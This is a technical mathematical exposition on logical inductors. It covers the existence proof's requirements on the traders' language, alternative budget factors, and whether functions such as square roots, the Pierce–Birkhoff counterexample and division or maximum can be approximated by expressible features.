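The price that Brouwer's theorem guarantees may be irrational. For a trader who buys 1 − 2p² shares of φ at price p, the only such price is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. Since market prices must be rational, the market maker lets the trader gain up to 2^(−n) dollars on day n. On day 5 the limit is about 3.1 cents. At a price of 0.7 the trader buys 0.02 shares and gains 0.6 cents if φ is true, so 0.7 is acceptable. On day 8 the limit is about 0.4 cents, so 0.7 is no longer acceptable, but 0.707 is. The limits for all days add up to one dollar, which is the most the firm can ever gain.

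The market maker finds the prices by brute force. It goes through the lists of rational prices for the sentences concerned, using exact fractions to calculate the firm's order at each list and its gain under every combination of truth values, until it finds a list at which no gain exceeds the limit. The search always ends because Brouwer's theorem guarantees prices that keep the gain below the limit, by continuity the gain also stays below the limit at all prices close enough to these, and some of those nearby prices are rational. The search may take extremely long, and how hard it is to find the prices depends on the operations in the language.

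The market maker doesn't need exact fractions, though they are convenient. Suppose it could calculate gains only approximately, but to any accuracy it chose. It could then calculate them to within a quarter of the limit and accept prices at which the result was at most three quarters of the limit. The true gain would be within the limit, and the search would still end. Trading strategies could therefore also use continuous functions whose values are not always rational, such as square roots.

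### What the existence proof requires of a language

Taken together, the three parts of the algorithm use the following properties of expressible features.

| Requirement | Where the proof uses it | Why expressible features meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A program can recognise a valid strategy | Listing the traders | Expressions follow a fixed grammar |
| Continuity in today's prices | Brouwer's theorem | All four operations are continuous |
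| Computable values at rational prices | Remaining wealth and the price search | The operations turn fractions into fractions |
| A computable bound on each expression | Making the sum over budgets finite | The bound follows from the parts of the expression |
| Closure under budgeting | Scaling each order | The language has multiplication, maximum and safe reciprocation |
| Closure under finite weighted sums | Forming the firm's strategy | The language has addition and rational constants |

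Closure means that the result of an operation is also an expression in the language. The language in which the firm writes its strategy must be closed, but it may be larger than the traders' own. For example, if the traders could use only addition and multiplication, the firm could still budget them with the full set of operations.

The published proof uses the computable bound, but this can also be avoided. On each day s, the firm could start a new copy of every trader k up to s. Let M be the number of shares that trader k would have traded before day s at the actual prices. The firm gives the new copy a budget of s + M and a weight of 2^(−k−s)/(s + M), so all the copies together can lose at most a dollar. If the trader's net worth always stays above −c dollars, the copies that start after day c never run out of money, because the trades they missed change net worth by at most M dollars.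 If the original trader exploits the market, one of these copies does too. The firm runs only finitely many copies on any day and calculates M from known prices, so it needs no bound over all possible prices.

The existence proof doesn't use two of the three conditions in the footnote of *Logical Induction*. The algorithm doesn't need compact expressions, since the firm can take as long as necessary to write them. It doesn't need expressive power either, because a language whose only strategy is to trade nothing satisfies every row of the table. In that language, every market would count as a logical inductor. The reasons for including many kinds of strategy must therefore come from the theorems about how logical inductors behave.

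### A budget factor without division

Safe reciprocation appears in the table only in the row on budgeting, and a different budget factor makes it unnecessary there as well. The derivation is worked out here and does not appear in *Logical Induction*. Let x be the possible loss divided by the remaining wealth. Replace the factor 1/max(1, x) with

g(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, x − 1)).

This factor is 1 when x is at most 1, falls linearly to 0 as x rises from 1 to 2, and stays at 0 after that. Calculating x doesn't require safe reciprocation, because the remaining wealth is a known number.

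| x | Original factor | Share of wealth lost | New factor | Share of wealth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With this change, a trader that has $2 left and might lose $5 makes no trade that day, whereas the original budgeter lets it risk the whole $2. If it might lose $3 instead, it places half its order and risks $1.50.

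The new factor is safe if g(x)·x never exceeds 1, since a trader then never loses more than it has. For x up to 1, the product is x itself. Between 1 and 2 it is

x(2 − x) = 1 − (x − 1)²,

which is at most 1. Above 2 it is 0. As before, the budgeter uses the smallest factor over all plausible worlds. In a world where the trader might lose money, a smaller factor only reduces the loss. In a world where the trader gains, the factor is never negative, so it can't turn the gain into a loss.

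The budgeter still has all three properties. For the first, suppose the original trader's net worth has stayed above −b in every plausible world, including after today's order. Then today's possible loss is less than the remaining wealth in each of those worlds, so x is below 1, every factor is 1, and the order doesn't change.

The proof of the second property starts from the first day on which the original trader's net worth falls to −b or lower in some plausible world. Before that day, the budgeted trader makes exactly the same trades as the original, so the budgeter calculates its remaining wealth correctly. On that day, the budgeted trader loses at most this wealth in any plausible world, so its net worth is at least −b. The stopping rule prevents any trades after that. Because the deductive process only adds sentences, every world that is plausible later was also plausible on that day,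 so the lower bound continues to hold.

The third property follows from the first. If a trader exploits the market, its net worth always stays above −b for some whole number b. With a budget of b, the budgeter never changes the trader's orders, so the budgeted trader also exploits the market.

The rest of the algorithm works as before. The new factor is continuous and lies between 0 and 1, so the firm can still bound its strategy and the market maker can still find prices. Prices may differ from those in the original market, since some traders now stay out on days when they would have spent all their money. Both markets satisfy the logical induction criterion.

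If no trader with the full language can exploit a market, neither can a trader with fewer operations, so a logical inductor also exists for the language without division. With the new factor, the algorithm can construct such a market using only the smaller language. The existence proof therefore gives no reason to include safe reciprocation. The theorem on conditional markets does, because its second trader has to copy the first trader's orders exactly.

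### Rescaling a series of investments

Many theorems about logical inductors depend on Garrabrant and colleagues' return-on-investment lemma, and its proof rescales trades as the budgeter does. A trader has a return of ε if its final net worth, in every world consistent with the theory, is at least ε times the total number of shares it ever buys or sells. Suppose an efficient program can produce a series of traders that all have the same positive return ε. By the lemma, the number of shares the kth trader trades in a logical inductor's market tends to 0 as k grows. Otherwise a single trader could copy the whole series and exploit the market.

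The copying trader must limit its risk, because each investment may take a long time to pay off. It starts with a dollar, sets aside enough to cover every investment that has not yet secured its profit, and copies each new trader only on the scale that the rest allows. This works if no trader in the series trades more than one share in total, since a trader can't lose more than a dollar per share. The proof ensures this by dividing each trader's orders by max(1, α), where α is the total number of shares that the trader buys or sells. A trader that would trade four shares for a guaranteed profit of 40 cents then trades one share for a profit of 10 cents, with the same return of 10 per cent.

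Unlike the trading firm, the copying trader must be efficiently computable, so it may not be able to compute the market's prices in the time allowed. The lemma assumes that α is an expressible feature, and safe reciprocation converts α into the required scaling factor.

The factor g cannot replace division here because it is 0 for any α of 2 or more. If every trader in the series traded four shares, the copying trader would never trade and would make no profit. Stopping a trader that orders too much is acceptable in the budgeter because the same trader will not be stopped under a larger budget. The copying trader has no second version of the investment to use instead.

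If the totals have a common bound that is known in advance, scaling every order by a constant is enough. For example, the proof of the theorem on how early prices approach their later values uses traders who each buy a combination of at most one share in total and later sell it again. This means α is at most 2, so the copying trader can halve every order.

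## Continuous strategies that the language cannot write exactly

The existence proof works for any continuous strategy whose values a program can approximate. But traders may use only expressible features, and many continuous functions of prices are not expressible. Whether this matters depends on how closely a trader can approximate such a function with the operations it has. The arguments in this section are original and unpublished, except for well-known theorems and the results of named sources.

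### What all expressible features have in common

Expressible features are not only continuous but also limited in how steeply they can change. A function is *Lipschitz* if there is a number K such that changing every price by at most t changes the function's value by at most K·t. One can calculate a suitable K from the parts of an expression:

- For a price, K is 1, and for a rational constant it is 0.
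- For a sum, add the two Ks. For a maximum, take the larger one.
- For a product, multiply each factor's K by the other factor's bound (the firm's rules for bounds apply here) and add the results.
- Safe reciprocation leaves K unchanged, since 1/x never has a slope steeper than 1 when x is at least 1.

The strategy max(−1, min(1, 100·(1/2 − pₙ(χ)))), for example, has a K of 100.

The *price cube* of an expressible feature is the set of all possible values of the prices it uses. This cube can also be divided into finitely many pieces so that the feature is a quotient of two polynomials on each piece. The pieces are *semialgebraic*, meaning that they are defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, the safe conditional price min(1, x/max(d, y)) has three pieces: it equals x/y where y ≥ d and x ≤ y, x/d where y < d and x ≤ d, and 1 everywhere else.

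The denominators in these quotients stay bounded away from 0. Suppose a feature equals P/Q on some piece, with |Q| at least c > 0 there. Adding or multiplying two features multiplies their denominators, so the new denominator also stays bounded away from 0. Taking a maximum only cuts the pieces into smaller ones. Safe reciprocation gives 1 where P/Q is below 1, and Q/P where P/Q is at least 1. In the second case |P| is at least |Q|, so the new denominator P also has size at least c.

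### The square root of a price

A trader might want to buy √p shares of a sentence that costs p. The function √p is continuous, but no expressible feature equals it, because expressible features have rational values at rational prices and √p is irrational at p = 1/2.

That proof would fail if the language had a constant for every real number, but √p would still be inexpressible because it is not Lipschitz. Between p = 0 and p = 0.0001, √p rises by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in price, and this ratio grows without limit as the second price approaches 0.

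Excluding prices near 0 does not make √p expressible. If √p equalled a ratio of polynomials P/Q on any interval of prices, then P² would equal p·Q² there, and therefore everywhere. This is impossible because P² has even degree and p·Q² has odd degree.

### A quotient that is undefined at one point

Let r(x, y) be x³/(x² + y²), with the value 0 when both prices are 0. Since x² is at most x² + y², r is at most x, so it approaches 0 as the prices do and is continuous. It takes rational values at rational prices and is Lipschitz with constant K = 2. It is also a quotient of polynomials on each of two pieces, if we count the origin as one piece.

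It fails only the condition on denominators. Suppose that r were an expressible feature. Some of its pieces may be mere curves or points, but finitely many of those cannot fill the area around the origin. So there is a piece that contains a small disc somewhere and also contains points as close to the origin as we like. On this piece r = P/Q, which gives

P·(x² + y²) = Q·x³.

Two polynomials that agree on a disc agree everywhere, even at complex numbers. Setting x = iy, where i is the square root of −1, makes the left side 0, because x² + y² = −y² + y² = 0. On the right, x³ is nonzero whenever y is, so Q(iy, y) must be 0 for every nonzero y, and by continuity Q(0, 0) is 0. But Q stays at least c in size on the piece, including at points arbitrarily close to the origin, so by continuity Q(0, 0) cannot be 0.

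Zooming in also shows why the language cannot express r exactly. Closer and closer to any point, an expressible feature looks more and more like a surface made of finitely many flat facets. But r is curved, and doubling both prices doubles its value, so it looks equally curved at every scale around (0, 0). At prices (t, 0), (t, t/2) and (t, t), its values are t, 0.8t and 0.5t, however small t is.

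Algebraic geometers know this function well. Fichou, Monnier and Quarez (2014), in *Continuous functions in the plane regular after one blowing-up*, use it as their typical example of a continuous function that is a quotient of polynomials but has no formula with a denominator that is never 0. They show that its slope in the x direction is

(x⁴ + 3x²y²)/(x² + y²)²

away from the origin. This is 1 on the x-axis and 0 on the y-axis, so the slope has no limit at the origin. A kink alone would not exclude r from the language, since max(x, y) has one too.

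Bilski (2026), in *On piecewise-regular and quasirational functions*, studies *piecewise-regular* functions, which are continuous and equal a quotient of polynomials on each of finitely many semialgebraic pieces. Each denominator must be nonzero on its own piece but may approach 0 at the edge. Every expressible feature is piecewise-regular, but r is piecewise-regular and not expressible. Bilski proves that every piecewise-regular function on the whole space equals a single fraction wherever the fraction's denominator isn't 0. The denominator is a polynomial, and the numerator is a sum of continuous functions that each equal a polynomial up to sign, as |x − y| does.

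### The Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture

Both examples involve a root or a quotient. Without safe reciprocation, the language produces only continuous functions that equal a polynomial on each of finitely many semialgebraic pieces. The *Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture* is that addition, multiplication and maximum, starting from variables and real constants, produce every such function. (A trader has only rational constants.) An equivalent version is that every such function is a maximum of finitely many minimums of polynomials.

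Garrett Birkhoff and Richard Pierce raised a related question in 1956, and Melvin Henriksen and John Isbell later stated the conjecture formally. *A connectedness theorem for real spectra of polynomial rings* suggests naming it after all four. Louis Mahé and Gustave Efroymson proved the conjecture for two variables. Some experts came to doubt it because it was hard to prove for more. *Extension of the two-variable Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture to generalized polynomials* (2010) already leaned towards the view that it was false for more than two variables.

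Lai and Lim (2025), in *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines*, prove the conjecture for functions whose pieces have flat boundaries. A condition such as "φ costs more than ψ" gives a flat boundary, while "the product of the two prices is above 0.2" gives a curved one.

For curved boundaries, Lai, Lim and Ren (2026), in *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false*, give a counterexample with 30 variables. The variables are the entries of two symmetric 5×5 matrices, X and Y, with 15 independent entries each. Let P be the product XY, and let h be the smallest of the 40 quantities

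Pᵢᵢ + 4Pᵢⱼ and Pᵢᵢ − 4Pᵢⱼ

for i different from j. The function f equals h where both h and the determinant of X are positive, and 0 elsewhere.

To check that f is continuous, suppose that h is positive. Each diagonal entry of P is then more than four times the size of each of the four other entries in its row, so it is larger than those four combined. A matrix with this property is invertible, so the determinant of X cannot be 0 where h is positive. Any path from the region where f equals h to a region where the determinant is negative therefore passes through points where h is 0 or less, and f falls to 0 along the way.

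The proof that polynomials and maximum cannot produce f relies on how f behaves near the origin. Doubling all 30 variables multiplies f by 4. If f were a maximum of minimums of polynomials, terms of degree 3 and higher would therefore not matter near the origin, and the signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most 2 would determine where f is positive. But the determinant of X has degree 5. For any finite list of polynomials of degree at most 2, Lai and colleagues construct two points such that each polynomial on the list has the same sign at both, but f is positive at one and 0 at the other.

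The paper is a preprint dated 9 September 2026. Lai and colleagues found the counterexample with a system that combined several language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, after attempts with a single model failed. They also report counterexamples in 5, 6, 7, 22, 24 and 72 variables, and say they have verified the cases of 5, 6, 7, 30 and 72 variables in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A counterexample in five variables also gives one in any larger number of variables, because it need not depend on the extra ones. If the result holds up, the conjecture is true for one or two variables and false for five or more. The cases of three and four remain open.

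Safe reciprocation doesn't rescue f. Let each of the 30 variables be a price minus 1/2, so that the origin becomes the point where all the prices are 50 cents, and multiply the variables by a small number t. Any expressible feature then behaves like

A + B·t + C·t²

up to smaller terms. Here A is a constant. On each of finitely many regions, B is linear and C is quadratic in the 30 variables, and the signs of finitely many polynomials of degree at most 2 determine the region. Addition and multiplication preserve this form. So does maximum, which compares A first, then B, then C. So does safe reciprocation, because 1/u has an expansion of the same kind around any u of at least 1. For f itself, A and B are 0 and C equals f. The signs of polynomials of degree at most 2 would again determine where f is positive, which Lai and colleagues rule out. So a function can be continuous, Lipschitz and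 polynomial on each piece, and still not be an expressible feature.

### How large an error a trader can afford

All these functions have expressible approximations. By the Weierstrass approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a closed interval and any positive error, some polynomial stays within that error of the function on the whole interval. The theorem also holds for continuous functions of k prices on the k-dimensional price cube, and in both cases the polynomial's coefficients can be rational.

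A valuation feature may depend on infinitely many prices, as this sum over all sentences does:

pₙ(φ₁)/2 + pₙ(φ₂)/4 + pₙ(φ₃)/8 + …

Stopping after m terms changes its value by at most 2^(−m). More generally, for every valuation feature and any error above 0, some finite set of prices determines the feature's value to within that error. Expressible features can therefore approximate every valuation feature.

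A trader trades every day, however, and small daily errors can add up to a large loss. The following lemma gives a sufficient bound on these errors. Take two traders and, for each day n, add up the absolute differences between the numbers of shares they order in each sentence. Suppose this total is at most eₙ for every possible price history. If e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … is a finite number E, then one trader exploits a given market exactly when the other does.

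To prove this, let ξ and ξ′ be the two traders' orders for a sentence that costs p, and let w be 1 if the sentence is true in some world and 0 if it is false. The two trades differ in value by

(ξ − ξ′)·(w − p).

Since w − p lies between −1 and 1, a share can gain or lose at most a dollar, so the difference is at most |ξ − ξ′| dollars. Summed over all sentences, the difference is at most eₙ dollars on day n, and summed over all days it is at most E dollars. The two traders' net worths therefore differ by at most E dollars in any world on any day. If one trader's net worth has a lower bound, so does the other's, and the same is true of an upper bound.

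With a daily error of 1/n², E is π²/6, so the two traders' total values never differ by more than $1.65. A daily error of 1/n is too large for the lemma because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. It exceeds 14 after a million days, and a trader whose profit grows slowly might lose all of it to errors.

The lemma also doesn't cover strategies that jump. The discontinuous strategy for χ drops by two shares at 50 cents, so any continuous strategy must differ from it by nearly a share or more at some price close to 50 cents. Making the continuous strategy fall more steeply moves these prices closer to the jump but does not reduce the largest error.

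### Translating one language into another

We can use the lemma to compare languages. Suppose a program translates strategies from language A into language B. Given a strategy in A and a whole number m, it writes a strategy in B that differs from the original by at most 1/m shares in total at every price history. Suppose also that its running time is polynomial in m and in the length of the original.

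Running the translator on day n with m = n² then turns an efficiently computable trader in A into one in B. The trader's program and the translator both run in time polynomial in n, and the errors are summable. So if some trader in A exploits a market, some trader in B does too, and every logical inductor for B is also one for A. If there are translators in both directions, the two languages define the same logical inductors.

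The approximations may be fairly crude, because the translator's running time may grow with m itself, not just with the number of digits in m. For each of the three functions above, a program can write an approximation with an error of at most 1/n² in time polynomial in n.

| Function | Expressible approximation for day n | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| √p | Minimum of n² straight lines | 1/(4n²) |
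| r(x, y) | n⁴·x³ / max(1, n⁴·(x² + y²)) | 1/n² |
| f(X, Y) | max(0, min(h, 2n⁸·det X)) | 1/n² |

For the square root, mark the points on the graph of √p at which √p is 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and connect neighbouring points with straight lines. Because the graph bends downwards, the connected lines are the minimum of the m full lines

(m·p + j(j + 1)/m) / (2j + 1), for j from 0 to m − 1.

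With m = 2 this is min(2p, (2p + 1)/3), which is exact at 0, 25 cents and a dollar. In general, the error is at most 1/(4m). On day 10, a trader that uses m = n² writes 100 lines, and its error is at most 1/400 of a share.

For r, the trader puts a floor of d = 1/n⁴ under the denominator, which gives the expression in the table. This approximation equals r wherever x² + y² is at least d. Where x² + y² is smaller, both r and the approximation lie between 0 and x, and x is less than √d = 1/n², so they differ by less than 1/n². On day 10 the floor is 0.0001. At prices of 0.03 and 0.04 the approximation is exact. At 0.003 and 0.004, r is 0.00108 and the approximation is 0.00027, so the error is well below the permitted 0.01. The expression gets longer over time only because n⁴ has more digits.

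Replacing the test of whether det X is positive with a steep slope N·det X gives the approximation max(0, min(h, N·det X)) to f. It differs from f only where det X is positive but less than h/N, and h is small there. Each diagonal entry of P exceeds the combined size of the other entries in its row by at least h, so det P is at least h⁵ in size. Since det P is det X times det Y, and det Y is at most 1.75 in size because the entries of Y lie between −1/2 and 1/2, det X is at least h⁵/1.75. But det X is also less than h/N, so h is less than the fourth root of 1.75/N, which is below 1/n² when N = 2n⁸.

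A trader who orders √p, r or f shares of a sentence therefore has an expressible counterpart that exploits the same markets. The counterexample to the Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture shows that the language lacks some simple functions, but adding f as one more feature would not let traders exploit any new markets.

### Functions with no short approximation

The Weierstrass theorem doesn't limit how long the polynomial is. In the examples above, the function stays the same from day to day and only the required accuracy increases. A strategy could also depend on n different prices on day n, and then even a rough approximation may be too long to write.

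If each of n prices is either 0 or 1, there are 2^n combinations of prices and 2^(2^n) ways to assign 0 or 1 to every combination. For each assignment, there is a polynomial that takes the assigned values and changes gradually between them, with a K of at most n. Any two of these polynomials differ by 1 at some combination of prices, so no expression can be within 1/3 of both, and each polynomial needs its own expression.

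There are too few short expressions for each polynomial to have its own. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, fewer than 64^(L+1) expressions have at most L symbols, so L + 1 must be at least 2^n/6 to cover every polynomial. With 20 prices, some polynomial needs an expression of about 175,000 symbols, and each additional price doubles that length, so no program can write these expressions in polynomial time.

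A language with a short name for one such polynomial each day would have no translator into expressible features, so the lemma would not apply. The two languages might still define the same logical inductors. Two strategies can differ greatly at prices that a particular market never reaches, and a trader with an unusual strategy doesn't necessarily make money from it. Proving a difference would require a market that some trader with the new functions exploits but no ordinary trader exploits.

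### Allowing all continuous functions, or one more

Continuity is what matters for the existence of prices, but traders still may not use every valuation feature. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the set of all valuation features is "not computably enumerable", so no program could list the strategies for the trading firm.

Restricting traders to the continuous functions that a computer can evaluate to any accuracy would not solve the problem, because no program can list all of these functions. Suppose that a program could list all those of a single price as g₁, g₂, g₃, .... Let h be 0 at a price of 0, and at each price 1/k let it be either 0 or 1/k, whichever is further from gₖ(1/k). If the two distances are too close to tell apart, either choice will do. Between these prices, let h follow straight lines. Then h is continuous and a computer can evaluate it, but it differs from every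 function on the list. So any language that the firm can use has to leave out some computable continuous functions. By the Weierstrass theorem, the language can still contain approximations to all of them.

One can add a single function to the language, and the effect depends on how traders may combine it with the rest of the language. For the square root, suppose first that traders may use √p for any price p, but not the root of any other expression. Suppose also that they write each expression as a formula, so that a subexpression used twice appears twice.

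Approximating √p to within 1/n² is no longer enough, because a trader might order 2^n·√p shares, which multiplies the error by 2^n. By the rules for K, however, a formula of L symbols changes by at most 10^L times the change in its inputs. The trader therefore needs the root to about L digits, plus a few more to keep the sum of the daily errors finite.

The method with straight lines would need exponentially many lines for this accuracy. Heron's method, an ancient way to calculate square roots, is much shorter. It improves an estimate y by replacing it with the average of y and p/y. A trader can start with the smallest of the values

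(2^(−j) + 2^j·p)/2, for j from 0 to k,

which is never below √p and is at most 25 per cent above it if p is at least 4^(−k). One step of Heron's method reduces the error to 2.5 per cent, the next to about 0.03 per cent, and every further step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. If p is below 4^(−k), the root and the estimate are both at most 2^(−k), so their difference is negligible. The estimate stays above a known positive number, so safe reciprocation can do the division. Each step doubles the length of the formula, because y appears twice, but k digits take only about log₂ k steps. The length is polynomial in k, and adding √p for prices leaves the set of logical inductors unchanged.

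Suppose that traders may take the root of any expression, including another root. On day n, a trader could nest n roots to get p to the power 1/2^n. This function is 0 at p = 0 and 1/2 at p = 2^(−2^n). Any approximation with an error of at most 1/8 must rise by at least 1/4 between those two prices, so its K must be at least 2^(2^n)/4. A formula of L symbols has a K of at most 10^L, so L must be at least about 0.3·2^n. By day 20 the approximation needs more than 300,000 symbols, while the formula with roots has only about 20 root signs. The translation into expressible features therefore fails, and the lemma leaves open whether traders with nested roots could exploit markets that other traders cannot. The bound of 10^L applies only to formulas, because a circuit can reuse its intermediate results and turn 2 into 2^(2^n) with n multiplications, by repeated squaring.

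## Removing division, maximum or multiplication from the language

Removing an operation from the language leaves fewer traders, so every logical inductor for the full language is also one for the smaller language. But the set of logical inductors may grow, since a market that only the lost traders could exploit would now qualify. By the summable-error lemma, the set stays the same if a program can efficiently translate the lost traders into the smaller language. The question for each operation is therefore how long an expression must be to approximate it without using it. The translations below are original and unpublished, except for well-known theorems and results credited to named sources.

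### Division

If x is above 0 and at most 1, the geometric series gives

1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + (1 − x)³ + …

When x is at least d, the first k terms fall short of 1/x by at most (1 − d)^k/d, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. At x = 0.5, ten terms give 1.998 instead of 2. Convergence is much slower for small d. With d = 0.01, it takes 917 terms to guarantee an error below 0.01, and the number of terms required grows roughly in proportion to 1/d.

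Small values of d matter because safe reciprocation has to accept large inputs. Calculating 1/max(1, x) for x up to a million is equivalent to calculating 1/x with d at one millionth. Telgarsky (2017), in *Neural networks and rational functions*, multiplies a small x by a large constant c before using the series, then corrects for c afterwards. A continuous switch selects the right constant for each range of x.

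A shorter method uses tangent lines. For x between 1 and 2^k, start with the largest of the values

2·2^(−j) − x·4^(−j), for j from 0 to k.

Each of these is a tangent to the graph of 1/x, so it never lies above the graph, and the largest is at most one ninth too low. Replacing this estimate y with y·(2 − x·y) squares the relative error. At x = 3 the starting value is 0.3125, which is 6.25 per cent too low. One step gives 0.3320, which is 0.4 per cent too low, and a second reduces the error to 0.0015 per cent.

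An expression may also contain one division inside another. *Strong Approximate Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem* (Batziou, Hansen and Høgh, 2021) describes a method by Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis that postpones all divisions to the end by keeping a numerator N and a denominator D for every intermediate result. The rules for computing N and D are especially simple for expressible features.

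| Operation | New numerator | New denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Price or constant a | a | 1 |
| Sum | N₁·D₂ + N₂·D₁ | D₁·D₂ |
| Product | N₁·N₂ | D₁·D₂ |
| Maximum | max(N₁·D₂, N₂·D₁) | D₁·D₂ |
| Safe reciprocation of N₁/D₁ | D₁ | max(D₁, N₁) |

The denominators start at 1 and never fall below it, so every expressible feature equals N·1/max(1, D), where N and D contain no division. One safe reciprocation is therefore enough for any feature.

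In a formula of L symbols, N and D are at most 10^L in size. The tangent method then needs about 3.3·L lines, and the number of improvement steps grows only logarithmically with the number of digits required. The difficulty is the length of N and D, because safe reciprocation puts D₁ into both the numerator and the denominator. If a trader nests reciprocations only to a fixed depth, the length stays polynomial and the translation works. Division-free traders can therefore exploit any market that such traders exploit.

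Without that limit, the formulas may become exponentially long, although a circuit avoids this by computing D₁ once and reusing it. But traders who write circuits from the start can make D as large as 2^(2^n) by squaring a number repeatedly, and the method would then need about 2^n tangent lines. In these cases the lemma doesn't settle whether removing division adds logical inductors.

For a fixed condition ψ, the theorem on conditional markets still holds when division is removed from the language, even though its proof seemed to need exact division. Suppose Alice exploits the conditional market with a strategy that doesn't use division. To copy her, Bob divides only by max(d, y), where y is the price of ψ and d is a constant, and never by the result of another division. He can therefore replace each ratio with a division-free approximation accurate enough that his total error over all days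 is finite.

The return-on-investment lemma needs even less accuracy. The tangent lines alone are good enough for its division by max(1, α), where α is the trader's total number of shares. With this approximation, a trader with a total of three shares trades 0.94 of a share instead of exactly one, but its percentage return doesn't change.

### Maximum

Deleting maximum from the list of operations has no effect, because safe reciprocation already contains one. Write s(x) for 1/max(1, x), and suppose that u never exceeds a constant B of at least 1. Then

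B·s(B·s(u)) = max(1, u).

With B = 10 and u = 4, for example, s(4) is 0.25, ten times that is 2.5, s(2.5) is 0.4, and ten times that is 4. The general maximum follows from

max(x, y) = x + max(1, y − x + 1) − 1.

A program can always calculate a suitable B from the parts of the expression. It has to write x twice, but it can choose the shorter of the two expressions as x, which keeps the total length polynomial. Removing maximum from the language therefore requires removing safe reciprocation too, or replacing it with a smooth function such as 1/(1 + x²).

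If the language has only addition and multiplication, its features are polynomials. Since max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|)/2, how well these features can approximate the maximum depends on how well polynomials approximate |x|. *Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (Gosea and Antoulas, 2020) recounts Sergei Bernstein's result that on the interval from −1 to 1, the best polynomial of degree k has an error of about β/k for large k, where β is a constant between 0.278 and 0.286. An error of 0.01 therefore requires a degree of about 28. An error of 1/n² on day n requires a degree of about 0.28·n², which is feasible for a trader because its running time can be polynomial in n.

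This is enough for the trader that proves that prices converge. Let b be a function of today's price that is 1 up to 40 cents and falls in a straight line to 0 at 45 cents. Let s now be a function that is 0 up to 55 cents and rises to 1 at 60 cents. A trader that held H shares yesterday changes its holding today to

H + b·(1 − H) − s·H.

If the trader holds H shares, it buys a fraction b of the remaining 1 − H and sells a fraction s of H, so its new holding is b + (1 − b − s)·H. It never holds more than one share, and it gains at least 10 cents on each share that it buys and later sells. If the price keeps moving from below 40 cents to above 60, the trader exploits the market. Polynomials can replace b and s, with errors of at most 1/n² on day n. These errors don't accumulate, because each trade removes a fraction b + s of any earlier error in H. The formula also stays short, because H appears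 in it only once.

Polynomials fail when a threshold becomes much steeper over time. Suppose that on day n a trader's order rises from 0 to 1 as the price increases by 2^(−n) around 50 cents. With maximum, the trader only has to write the constant 2^n. A polynomial within 1/4 of this order must have a slope of at least 2^n/2 somewhere. By an inequality of Andrei Markov, a polynomial of degree k that stays this close to the order on the interval from 0 to 1 has a slope of at most 1.5·k². So k² must be at least 2^n/3, which makes the degree at least 592 on day 20 and over 600,000 on day 40. A formula's degree can't exceed the number of price symbols in it, so no program can write these polynomials as formulas in polynomial time.

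Translation therefore fails for formulas without maximum and division. As with the functions that have no short approximation, this doesn't prove that the smaller language has more logical inductors.

Adding the smooth reciprocal 1/(1 + x²) makes much better approximations possible. If Q is a polynomial that stays above a known positive number, C²·Q/(1 + (C·Q)²) gets arbitrarily close to 1/Q as the constant C grows. Traders can then approximate quotients of polynomials, and in 1964 Donald Newman found that such quotients approximate |x| with an error of at most 3·e^(−√k) at degree k. According to Gosea and Antoulas, the exact rate for the best quotients is 8·e^(−π√k). At degree 28 this is about 0.0000005, whereas the best polynomial has an error of 0.01. For the steep threshold on day 20, two quotients of degree about 46 keep the error within 1/400.

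The evidence on nested maxima comes from neural networks whose units calculate max(0, x) for a weighted sum x of their inputs. Telgarsky proves that a quotient of polynomials can replace the maximum in every unit, with degree on the order of ln(l/e)², where l is the number of layers and e is the permitted error. The proof assumes that the absolute values of each unit's weights and constant add up to at most 1, so that no layer magnifies errors from the previous one. Traders' features don't have this restriction. In a formula of L symbols, about L extra digits of precision compensate for the magnified errors, but a circuit can magnify errors far more.

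It also matters that the replacement keeps the layers. Telgarsky gives a network with 24 layers of at most two units each, and any single quotient of polynomials with 1,024 or fewer terms has an average error of at least 1/64 from it on the interval from 0 to 1. The network's graph crosses the height 1/2 thousands of times. For a quotient to cross that height as often, a polynomial must have a root at each crossing, and its number of terms limits how many positive roots it can have.

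Layers can even make up for the lack of division. Repeatedly replacing x with x·(3 − x²)/2 moves any number between 0 and 1 towards 1, and any number between −1 and 0 towards −1. Multiplying the result by the original x gives approximately |x|. Starting from 0.1, eight steps reach 0.998, which gives 0.0998 for |0.1|. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of correct digits, and each step takes only a few operations in a circuit. In a formula, each step triples the number of copies of x, so eight steps produce 6,561 copies. Traders who write circuits can therefore replace maxima with polynomials using few operations, provided that the intermediate values don't become too large. *Data-driven discovery of Green's functions* (2022) similarly composes quotients of low degree, and needs smaller networks than Telgarsky's method.

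### Multiplication

Safe reciprocation also contains multiplication. If x lies between 1 and B, and K is a constant of at least B·(B + 1), then

K·s(K·(s(x) − s(x + 1))) = x·(x + 1),

where s again stands for safe reciprocation. The reason is that 1/x − 1/(x + 1) equals 1/(x·(x + 1)). With x = 3 and K = 100, the difference is 1/12, and the expression returns 12. Subtracting x leaves x², and squares give products through

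x·y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Addition, multiplication by rational constants and safe reciprocation are enough to produce every expressible feature exactly, though the formula may be much longer. This works because adding a large enough constant to any bounded quantity makes it at least 1, where safe reciprocation is the same as ordinary reciprocation.

Removing multiplication therefore also means removing safe reciprocation. What remains is the *piecewise-linear fragment*, the features that traders can write with addition, multiplication by rational constants, and maximum. Some traders from earlier proofs already belong to it. The trader that compares φ with ¬¬φ orders b − a shares of one and a − b of the other, where a and b are the two prices. (The cash term multiplies these orders by prices, but the trader doesn't have to write it.) The trader that proves convergence can use a different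 rule for its holding,

max(b, min(H, 1 − s)),

where b and s are the buying and selling functions from before. This raises the holding to b if it was lower and reduces it to 1 − s if it was higher. The trader still buys only below 45 cents and sells only above 55.

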